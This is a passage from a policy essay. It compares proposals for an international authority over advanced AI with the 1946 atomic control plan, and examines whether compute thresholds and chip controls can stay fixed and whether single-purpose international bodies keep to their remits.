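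Bostrom's more important point is that founding an international laboratory does nothing by itself to stop rival laboratories. That would take a separate agreement in which every capable state gave up its own projects. States willing to sign one might also accept a shareholder-owned company as the only lawful developer. He concedes that they might yield more readily to a joint project than to an American company, but he is right that the laboratory and the ban on rivals are separable. The ban is what would make MAGIC and Forethought's project single-technology authorities, and it is also the part that strong states would find hardest to accept.

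Under open global investment, a government that feared being cut off from American AI could buy shares and still run its own programme. Bostrom expects that owning shares would make rivals somewhat less eager to race, but he does not claim that it would stop them.

| | Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Scher and colleagues: draft agreement | Bostrom: open global investment |
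|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it would own** | The only advanced AI facility and its models | Models and inventions; private companies do the building | Nothing; chips stay with their owners | Companies own the models; investors worldwide own the companies |
| **What it would forbid** | All other training above about 10²⁴ FLOP | Unapproved training by members above 10²⁷ FLOP | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100s, some research | Nothing globally; host countries set their own rules |
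| **Who would vote** | Not specified | Governments, by shareholding; US 52% | US and China, by consensus | Shareholders |
| **Who would enforce** | Member states, through cloud companies and export controls | Members, by cutting off benefits and trade | Member states, with force as a last resort | National courts and regulators |
| **When it would end** | Not specified | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner | No fixed date; when superintelligence can be built safely | No fixed date; meant for the period before full superintelligence |

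### Proposals from 2026

Governments discussed the danger more openly in 2026, but mostly in general terms. At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race. He welcomed the calls for slower development and more coordination, and said the urgency required practical solutions.

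The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has proposed an agreement that would avoid both a monopoly and a permanent ban. In the scenario *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could presumably destroy the others' computing power if the deal broke down.

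This is almost the reverse of MAGIC, which would keep its research secret and allow no competitors. Having many developers at the same level would make it harder for any one of them to dominate the rest, which weakens the charge of tyranny. But if the agreement collapsed, many developers would be close to superintelligence. The atomic plan had a similar weakness because it would have spread its plants across different countries.

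On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched a non-profit AI research laboratory named EFAI in Paris, although it is not a single-technology authority. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), it will have computing time on public machines and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

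EFAI resembles a consortium because several governments will share a laboratory. But it will not stop anyone else from training a model, and its purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. The French president's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), presents it as a step towards "sovereign" European AI. The governments are pooling their resources to gain control over AI, but a single-technology authority would require them to give up such control.

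The laboratory could still affect the prospects for a wider agreement. Forethought suggests that America's allies might threaten to build their own AGI to win a real say in a joint project. When European governments tried to bargain over satellites in the 1960s, they considered threatening to build a rival system but found that they lacked the technology. EFAI does not yet give them much more to bargain with, because it has a little over €1 billion and a single training run may soon cost hundreds of times as much.

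## Can the boundary of the controlled technology stay fixed?

An authority with a narrow remit needs a line between the dangerous activities it controls and the safe ones it leaves alone. The atomic plan drew the line around uranium, thorium and certain nuclear plants, and the AI plans draw it at a threshold number of computing operations or chips. New knowledge can make such a line obsolete, because a harmless activity may become a step towards a weapon once somebody finds a better method. The authority then has to expand its control or leave a dangerous activity uncontrolled.

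*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that the line between safe and dangerous atomic work "will not stay fixed", and said that an agency unable to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence. Doubts about one part of the line became public within two weeks.

### Denatured fuel

The board wanted to leave research reactors and some power stations in national hands, and its case for this depended heavily on "denaturing" their fuel. The Authority would mix the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, whose atoms have a different weight but behave the same way chemically. The mixture would still run a reactor, but a government that wanted to make a bomb from it would have to separate the isotopes again. Ordinary chemistry cannot do that, so the government would need a smaller version of the plants at Oak Ridge.

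The fuel in a small research reactor would be denatured, and there would be too little of it for a bomb. A power station would hold more fuel, so its safety would depend mainly on denaturing and some supervision. The board called this case "more marginal". Time magazine called the statement about denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

On 9 April 1946, twelve days after the report came out, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had sat on the board. The scientists said that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself, and that some denatured materials could still explode, though much less effectively. They estimated that a government would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months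 if it already had a plant. Denaturing therefore provided a useful delay only if the Authority could be reasonably sure that nobody had a hidden plant.

The scientists still expected denaturing to help, and the board had never proposed to rely on it alone. But it worked less well for plutonium than the board had hoped. The unwanted isotopes tend to set off the chain reaction too early, which spoils a simple bomb. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, some of the advisers already knew of better designs that might avoid this, and tests in the late 1940s showed that those designs worked. Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that denaturing is impossible is therefore fair for plutonium. Diluting uranium makes it much harder to use in a bomb, but experts still disagree about how much dilution is enough.

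### The 20% line

When the United States began to export research reactors in 1954, it had to decide how much enriched uranium other countries could safely hold. Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission reported that uranium containing 10% uranium 235 was unsuitable for a practical weapon. He thought that uranium between 10% and 20% was safe only in limited amounts, and proposed that no country hold more than 2/C^1.7 kilograms, where C is the share of uranium 235. The formula allows 100 kilograms at 10% and 31 kilograms at 20%.

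Governments later dropped the limit on quantity but kept the 20% limit on enrichment. According to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a post by an international panel of experts on bomb materials, the superpowers then ignored that limit. They were using reactors to win allies, and sent fuel enriched to more than 90% to about forty countries. The 20% limit came back for new reactor exports after India's first nuclear test in 1974.

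The 20% enrichment limit is now in doubt again. In June 2024 five experts, including the physicist Richard Garwin, argued in the journal *Science* that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon. They estimated that between several hundred kilograms and a tonne of 19.75% uranium could explode with at least the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Many designs for small modern reactors need fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%, and Congress has put $2.7 billion into producing it. In January 2025 the US nuclear security agency said it planned to commission an independent study of the risk. Adopting a stricter limit would be much more expensive now than at the time of Hafstad's report seventy years ago, because an industry has grown up around the existing one.

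The outer boundary of the atomic plan has held much better. The board wanted controls that would stay valid for "the next decade or two", and it relied on "firm anchor points" in physics, above all the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. It admitted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The board also thought nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, would be impossible on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb six years later. Even so, a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so an authority that controlled uranium would have controlled hydrogen bombs too.

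An Atomic Development Authority would probably have had to extend its control to more activities within atomic energy, rather than to other technologies. The board asked how the Authority could take back activities left to nations if new discoveries showed they were dangerous. The board thought this problem was manageable but did not solve it. A country that depended on licensed power stations would have had good reason to resist giving them up.

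### Sixteen chips, four years later

Nothing in AI marks the boundary of control as firmly as uranium does for nuclear technology. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year as methods and data improve. Their limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips works only while a cluster that small would need years for an illegal training run.

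An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision that the draft uses to compare chips. Sixteen of them, working at half their maximum speed, do about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

After four years of threefold annual progress, a developer would need 81 times less computation for the same result. The same 16 chips could do the required computation, about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, in 18 days. Scher and colleagues' figure of two years assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic, which would cut the 18 days to nine.

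The 18-day model would be no better than one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and people can already download better models. The owner could also run the chips for the full four years, which is more worrying. With the improved methods, that run would equal about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a small hidden cluster could train a model close to the biggest of that year.

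To keep banning the same models, the authority would have to lower its limit to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 10²² below which the draft lets people train without permission. It would also have to look for smaller clusters. After another two and a half years, a single H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2025, could do the 18-day run. Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a 49% annual rise in performance per dollar since 2023, which would cut the price of a 16-chip cluster by about four-fifths in four years.

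Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the trend continued, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think trying would be morally undesirable. An authority that monitored them would be conducting surveillance in private homes, as Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would.

They therefore want to restrict research to stop the fall in the computation AI needs. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. An authority that only lowered its limits each year might get no warning of the next jump. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, which would make the limits of little use.

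### Is threefold the right rate?

Threefold a year is near the bottom of the range of recent estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an estimate that the computation needed halves every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. These figures and the draft's threefold may not be independent, because they all appear to come from the same 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

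Newer estimates are higher and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold by comparing models directly, but its individual results range from twofold to four-hundredfold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, written by a co-author of the draft agreement, estimates about sixtyfold by tracking the smallest training run that had reached each level of ability.

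| Fall in computation each year | Where the figure comes from | Time until 16 chips need only 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year 11 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team | 1 year 1 month |

These rates come from a period when developers were free to use ever more chips, so a cap on training might slow progress even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more computation in larger training runs. If that is right, much of the apparent progress came from building bigger models and would stop if nobody could build them. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago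 also report that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test.

The evidence for this is still thin. The first finding rests on experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI points out that better training data may also explain much of the progress. Developers can use a strong model to produce training material for a weak one, and in an early example this preserved 97% of a model's abilities with 3% of the computation. The draft agreement would leave existing models in use, so people could keep doing this below the limits. A cap would probably slow the fall in required computation, but it would be unwise to rely on a cap to stop it.

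### Which technologies can states control?

Political scientists have looked for a more general answer by comparing 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, to see how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. They focused on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, close inspection will reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

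Some technologies changed over time, so the comparison covers 29 cases. States had the least trouble with technologies that were easy to distinguish and had few uses. Only early satellites and long-range rockets after 1970 met both conditions. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets did not, so the United States could drop its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

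In sixteen cases, the technology was widely used, but its military versions were easy to distinguish from civilian ones, as with warships. States often managed to limit these technologies with few or no inspections. The 1922 naval treaty had no inspectors because a battleship's guns and armour were hard to mistake for anything on a merchant ship.

Five technologies were widely used and had military uses that were hard to distinguish from civilian ones: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology after 1970. The only agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as a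 weapon. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but the United States feared what they would reveal.

Nuclear technology belongs to the remaining six cases, technologies that have few uses but whose civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors need close access. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft, and most governments have been willing to let them in. This supports the board's decision to build its plan around uranium. It doesn't explain why the Soviet Union refused in 1946, when foreign surveyors would have found targets for American bombs. The comparison is meant to isolate the effect of technology from other influences on a negotiation, and sorting the cases required a good deal of judgement.

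The political scientists expect AI to fall into the worst group, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest that states regulate what people do with AI rather than who may have it. They admit that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which would not help if the violation caused a catastrophe that nobody survived.

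Their comparison left out components such as microprocessors, but the AI plans would control AI through its chips. A large training cluster is much easier to recognise than a piece of software, and with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Chips may therefore make AI distinguishable enough to control, although the same data centres also serve armies and companies with secrets to protect. At the most sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated monitoring.

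### How long will chips serve?

An authority can stay narrow as long as the dangerous activity needs something scarce and visible. Uranium turned out to be less scarce than the board believed, but bomb-makers still need it, and they need conspicuous plants to process it. By contrast, someone can write a computer virus with only an ordinary computer.

Advanced AI chips are scarce for now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. He thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

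Chips are easier to find when many of them are together. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. If the computation needed to train a dangerous model fell a hundredfold, a training run that needed 10,000 chips would need only 100. This would take a little over four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, two years if it fell tenfold and just over one if it fell sixtyfold. Developers could also spread a training run over many small clusters that are individually legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but capable opponents might evade the traffic checks.

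Controlling chips would be much less effective if somebody trained a dangerous model before the controls began. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. An authority would then have to monitor small clusters too, and check what people were using them for. Ordering the owner to delete the model would not be enough, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain.

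Controlling chips could therefore keep an AI authority narrow for some years, but probably not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last. If AI requires less and less computation, it will again come to resemble the technologies that states have hardly ever managed to control. A research ban is meant to prevent this.

### Can a research ban be narrow?

Scher and colleagues reply that a ban on research can be limited. Theirs would cover only work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and would not restrict applications such as medicine. They concede that the ban might have to be "somewhat broad within AI", but hope it would do negligible harm elsewhere.

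Scientists have accepted narrow bans before. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with DNA, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous germs. But they could name the experiments they wanted to stop. In AI, a more efficient training method for a medical model may work just as well for a general one, and the method's inventor may not know until someone tries it.

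The draft's ban already covers research on designing and making AI chips, and it might later extend to AI modelled on the brain or to consumer hardware that is good at training AI. This is still a single subject, but it is much broader than big training runs.

Even a ban this broad might not hold for long. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their work.

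Someone would also have to keep revising the boundary, and the draft is clearer about this than the atomic plan was. The Director-General, who would head the technical staff, could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. This would let the authority react quickly to a discovery while giving two rival governments a check on it. Scientists in other countries would have no such check, and a change could make their work illegal immediately.

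## Do international bodies created for one purpose keep to it?

An authority's remit can widen even without new discoveries about the technology it controls. Its staff might look for new work, its members might find it useful for other jobs, or its original task might turn out to require control of something closely related. A narrow remit offers little protection if it lasts only ten years. People have argued since the 1940s about how often remits grow, and there is now some statistical evidence.

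### Mitrany's agencies and Haas's spillover

The political scientist David Mitrany favoured international bodies with single functions because he did not want a world state. In his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*, he proposed separate agencies for practical needs such as railways, shipping and aviation. Each would have only the powers its job required and cover whatever area the job involved. No government would stand above them, an arrangement Ashworth (2017) describes as "an order without an orderer" in *David Mitrany on the international anarchy*.

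Mitrany had an American model in mind, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Lilienthal ran. The agency worked across parts of seven states without replacing any of their governments. According to *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013), Mitrany became an expert on it and thought it an inspiring success.

Much of the safety in Mitrany's scheme came from dividing the work among dozens of agencies, so that none could easily dominate the others. An authority over atomic weapons or AGI would have the narrow subject he recommended, but no agencies of equal power alongside it. Most of his agencies would also have provided services, so a country that disliked one could have stopped using it without losing much. Mitrany did want the whole system to grow until it would "make frontiers meaningless", but he expected it to grow by adding agencies rather than by enlarging a single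 one.

Ernst Haas, another political scientist, was less sure that functions would stay separate. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in 1952 to run a common market in those two goods. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he argued that integrating one sector creates pressure to integrate others, a process he called spillover. For instance, railways can undermine a common market in coal by charging more to carry foreign coal, so governments that want the market to work have a reason to regulate freight rates too. Companies and trade unions then start to lobby the new body instead of their own governments, and its officials make more proposals.

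Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, place the theory's best years before the mid-1960s, when events in Europe seemed to support it. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from European meetings for half a year, largely to stop majority voting. Haas himself backed away from the theory, writing in 1975 that the study of regional integration should be subordinate to the study of interdependence in general (quoted in *The Choice for Europe*). Spillover still describes a real pressure, but governments can resist it.

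The pressure to expand should be strongest where an authority cannot do its job without controlling related activities. The board of consultants seems to have understood this when it kept the Atomic Development Authority out of selling electricity. An AI authority would find it harder to keep to its purpose, because chips, data centres and research methods all have many other uses.

### Could a government only prevent war?

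World federalists had a similar argument about how much a world government would have to do. Thomas Finletter, a former adviser to the US secretary of state, wanted one that would only regulate armaments and prevent aggression. In a lecture printed in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* in March 1948, he called anything broader completely unrealistic but thought his limited version was feasible within a few years.

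His main target was the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, a group of scholars at the University of Chicago. Its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) declared that "peace and justice stand or fall together". On this view, a government that only kept the peace would have to defend existing borders and poverty against everyone who suffered from them. The committee's world government would therefore levy taxes, issue money, regulate trade, supervise migration laws and have the final say on new states. The draft also made earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race.

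The Chicago committee was probably right that a peace enforced without justice would provoke resistance. But making the enforcing body responsible for justice too brings back almost every objection to world government, because people disagree about justice at least as much as about war.

Even the limited plans were fairly broad. The World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947) proposed a government to prevent another world war, with supranational armed forces, taxes independent of the member states, and ownership of atomic development and of "other scientific discoveries capable of mass destruction". This last category had no fixed boundary, because nobody knew what scientists would discover.

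Some supporters of limited world government also expected it to grow. In 1958 the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published a detailed plan to disarm every country and give the only remaining armed force to a reformed United Nations. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* calls it minimalist but notes that it would have made the United Nations Charter easier to amend so that the organisation's powers could expand. According to *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy* (1955), an earlier draft would have barred nations from withdrawing. Combining easy amendment with a ban on withdrawal is dangerous because members could join a body with one task and be unable to leave after it took on many more.

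Finletter compared his limited government to the United States, which in 1787 gave its federal government only specific powers. He admitted that court rulings and constitutional amendments had since enlarged those powers so much that there was "practically no difference" between the federal government and a central government like France's. He wanted his world government to start with even fewer powers, but a limited start had not stopped the American government from expanding.

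### Who decides where competence ends?

An international body, unlike a state, has no general competence to act. It has only the powers its founders gave it, and this is the legal protection against growth in its remit. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* calls this rule the "principle of speciality".

Treaty drafters cannot foresee everything, however. In September 1948 Jewish militants in Jerusalem murdered Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator. The United Nations wanted compensation, but its Charter did not mention such claims. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled that the organisation could bring a claim, because its powers included those conferred "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

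Judge Green Hackworth dissented, arguing that an organisation should have an implied power only if it needs that power to use another that the treaty expressly grants. The two rules could give an AI authority very different powers. If a treaty let the authority inspect data centres, Hackworth's rule would presumably let it hire engineers and rent offices nearby. If the treaty gave it the duty of preventing superintelligence, the majority's rule might let it read researchers' messages.

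In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. It reasoned that the organisation could deal with the health effects of a nuclear attack whether or not the attack was legal, so the question lay outside the organisation's competence. States had disagreed about this during the case. According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, some wanted such agencies to keep to the tasks written in their constitutions, plus any implied powers absolutely necessary for those tasks.

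The International Court of Justice's refusal to answer the World Health Organization's question shows that an outside court can keep a specialised body to its subject. But the refusal had little practical effect, because the court answered a very similar question from the UN General Assembly on the same day. The case also reached the court only because the World Health Organization asked for an opinion. A government that thinks an international organisation has exceeded its remit usually cannot sue it there, because only states can be parties to the court's contested cases. The court's advisory opinions are also not normally binding.

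An international organisation usually decides for itself how far its powers extend. In 1962 the International Court of Justice said that each organ of the United Nations must, "in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". The court accepted the cost of peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo as a proper UN expense. France and the Soviet Union had refused to pay for some of these operations and continued to refuse after the opinion, so in practice the organisation's powers extended as far as its most powerful members would tolerate.

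The Chicago committee proposed a Grand Tribunal, one section of which would have heard disputes between the world government and its members. However, the president of the world republic would also have been chief justice and would have appointed the other judges, subject to a veto by two-thirds of the legislature. A member that accused the government of exceeding its powers would have had to make its case before judges appointed by the head of that government.

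### How often remits grow

The best statistics come from *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019), which covers 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. Based on the wording of the founding documents, the researchers classified 44 as task-specific, with fairly precise purposes such as regulating whaling, and 32 as general-purpose, with open-ended purposes such as the European Union's "ever closer union". For each year, they used eight legal, financial and organisational signs to record which of 25 policy areas each organisation handled.

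Between their founding and 2010, the general-purpose organisations added an average of 6.2 policy areas and the task-specific ones added about one. At the average annual rates, a general-purpose organisation took on a new area every five or six years and a task-specific one every 45 years. This suggests that most bodies with a precise purpose keep to it, which is encouraging for a single-technology authority.

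The open-ended treaties may not have caused the growth. Governments that already expect to cooperate on many things will write an open-ended treaty, and Hooghe and colleagues say it makes little sense to treat the treaty as causing the range of policies. They think both depend on how much the members have in common. General-purpose organisations tend to have few, similar members (a median of 10, compared with 110 for task-specific organisations). A global authority would include countries with very different religions, laws and politics, which would find it hard to agree on giving it more work.

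The United Nations is the most extreme exception to the statistical model in the *Online appendix for “A Theory of International Organization”* (2019). Its treaty is open-ended, but the model gives an organisation with such diverse members only a 13% chance of having one. Governments founded the United Nations to prevent another world war, and they would have a similar motive for creating an authority over a catastrophic technology. Fear may lead countries to grant broad powers to a body even if they have little in common with its other members.

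The count also covers only part of the tyranny charge, because it records how many subjects an organisation deals with but little about what the organisation may do within each one. An agency that began by checking a government's accounts and ended by searching its laboratories would show no growth. A narrow subject does not imply weak powers. Hooghe and Marks (2014) report that task-specific organisations tend to have more "pooling" than general-purpose ones, meaning that members more often give up their individual vetoes and accept collective decisions.

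An organisation's work can also change while its formal remit stays the same. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, collected 630,500 job advertisements from 234 international organisations between 2007 and 2024 and used a language model to sort them by subject. The official subjects of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural agency, have hardly changed for decades, but its advertisements show a declining share of work on education. The International Monetary Fund, which exists to keep the world's financial system stable, hired people to work on climate change on the grounds that climate affects the economy. An Australian government paper remarked that almost everything affects the economy, so the same reasoning could justify work on almost any subject.

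Liu argues that senior officials take on new subjects to keep the attention and money of their organisation's most powerful member, defined in the study as the one with the largest economy. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, organisations outside the field of AI moved into it only if their most powerful member had made it a priority. Organisations also pull back from a subject when that member loses interest. Those whose most powerful member was the United States did less on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

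Some of the apparent growth probably comes from how Liu classified the work. Liu finds that only about 60% of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work concerns energy and counts the rest, including health and farming, as outside its core mandate. But promoting the use of atomic energy for health and prosperity has been one of the agency's aims since its founding statute of 1956, so breeding better seeds with radiation fits its original purpose. The finding about powerful members is more relevant to a single-technology authority. Forethought's plan for AGI has an American majority, so officials would have a strong incentive to look for projects that Washington wanted.

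### Three bodies that grew

The Coal and Steel Community's remit did not grow very much, although it is the usual example of remit growth. In 1958 its six members added two other communities, one for the rest of the economy and one for atomic energy, through separate treaties that each country's parliament had to approve. Member states could also refuse to give European bodies more power. The French parliament stopped a plan for a common European army in 1954, and in 1959 ministers denied the Coal and Steel Community emergency powers to deal with a glut of coal.

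The European Coal and Steel Community, created to manage two goods, led within about forty years to a union with its own currency, courts and parliament. Caplan's fear that a narrow agency could end in political union is reasonable. But the European example is much less frightening than the one he had in mind, because the members agreed to each large step and one of them, Britain, could leave.

The United Nations Security Council expanded its role without a new treaty. The Charter lets it give binding orders when it finds a threat to peace, and the Council itself decides what counts as one. Until 2001 its orders nearly always concerned a particular country or conflict. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, it ordered every state, in Resolution 1373, to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money. In 2004 it ordered every state, in Resolution 1540, to pass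 laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. Neither resolution had an end date, and the Council's fifteen member governments had in effect legislated for the whole world without a vote in any parliament.

Both resolutions passed unanimously, and preventing nuclear terrorism is close to the Council's original purpose. But Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, so a government could use it to justify measures against peaceful opponents. The Council has enforced both resolutions mildly, mostly by asking for reports and offering advice. This suggests that a body can expand its powers very quickly when its leading members share a fear and no court can easily overrule them. An authority created to prevent a catastrophe would probably face similar conditions at times.

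International nuclear inspectors have gained powers while keeping to their original subject. Until the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency decided that its existing agreements allowed some improvements, such as taking dust samples in places its inspectors could enter. It concluded that it needed new legal authority for others, such as visits to uranium mines and to workshops that held no nuclear material. In 1997 it offered governments an additional agreement, which more than 140 states have since brought into force.

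It is reassuring that the agency asked before it took the larger powers, but this also means that a determined state can refuse them or later withdraw its consent. North Korea has never brought the additional agreement into force, and Iran applied it voluntarily only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

### Two that shrank

The International Seabed Authority is the existing body closest in legal form to the Atomic Development Authority. It controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention it was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, and the Authority could have limited how much metal they produced. A conference held fifteen years after commercial mining began could eventually have changed the rules for all members, including those that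 voted against the changes.

The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join on these terms. In 1994, just before the Convention came into force, governments agreed to drop the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the power to impose new rules on unwilling members. They also ended members' duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in the area the Authority controls.

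The Seabed Authority lost much of its power before it had begun work, because the countries with the money and technology could do without it. Those countries had little reason to hurry, since nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. Its history is better evidence that strong states can prevent a powerful authority from starting than that they can weaken one that is already operating.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model for AGI, shrank after it succeeded. Its members had promised to consult it before using rival international satellites that might cause it significant economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing systems were in the American national interest, and a private competitor, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite four years later. Intelsat lost more business to undersea fibre-optic cables. In 2000 the US Congress threatened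 to restrict its access to the American market unless it became a private company, which it did in 2001. A small intergovernmental office remained to ensure that poor and remote countries kept their service. In 2025 a competitor, SES of Luxembourg, bought the company.

Intelsat's officials could not have prevented its decline. The United States, its largest member, had turned against the arrangement, and customers had other ways to make telephone calls. A consortium with a monopoly on AGI would be designed to have no competitors, but it might still lose US support.

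None of these organisations had sole control of a weapon that could decide a war. The Coal and Steel Community could fine a steel company but had no soldiers. The atomic agency has inspectors but no bombs, and the Security Council depends on its members for all its force. When governments refused to pay, sign agreements or remain members, these bodies could not compel them on their own. The cases can therefore show only how officials and governments behave while governments hold the real power. An authority that ran the world's only advanced AI might hold that power itself, and these cases are not evidence of how its officials would then behave.

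### Which limits have worked

Expiry dates have a poor record of ending international bodies and treaties. The treaty that created the Coal and Steel Community lapsed in 2002 after fifty years, as planned, but by then the European Union had absorbed the Community's work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 was supposed to last no more than two years, but the Security Council has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2032.

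A deadline can still be useful as a time to bargain, as it was when the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat. This worked because other countries had by then become more important to the system. But under an AGI consortium, the other members might have grown weaker by the deadline, so an early one would protect them best. It would also protect them better if the authority's powers ended automatically unless nearly all members voted to keep them.

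Outside courts have done better, provided that somebody can bring a case and the judges do not depend on the body they are judging. A clause in one of the European Union's treaties, now Article 352, lets its governments act unanimously towards an agreed goal even where no other article gives them the power. In 1996 the European Court of Justice ruled that this clause could not be used to let the European Community join a separate human rights convention, because that would in effect amend the treaty. In 2000 it struck down a ban on tobacco advertising for a similar reason. The court has also allowed the Union's powers to grow a great deal.

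Courts can even restrain the Security Council a little. The Council had ordered a freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman it suspected of financing terrorism, without giving him a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European rules that carried out the order in his case. The court had no power over the Council, but the Council soon appointed an ombudsperson to review complaints from people on its list. The ruling had force because European governments, not the Council, controlled the banks. A court could do much less to restrain an authority that ran its own data centres.

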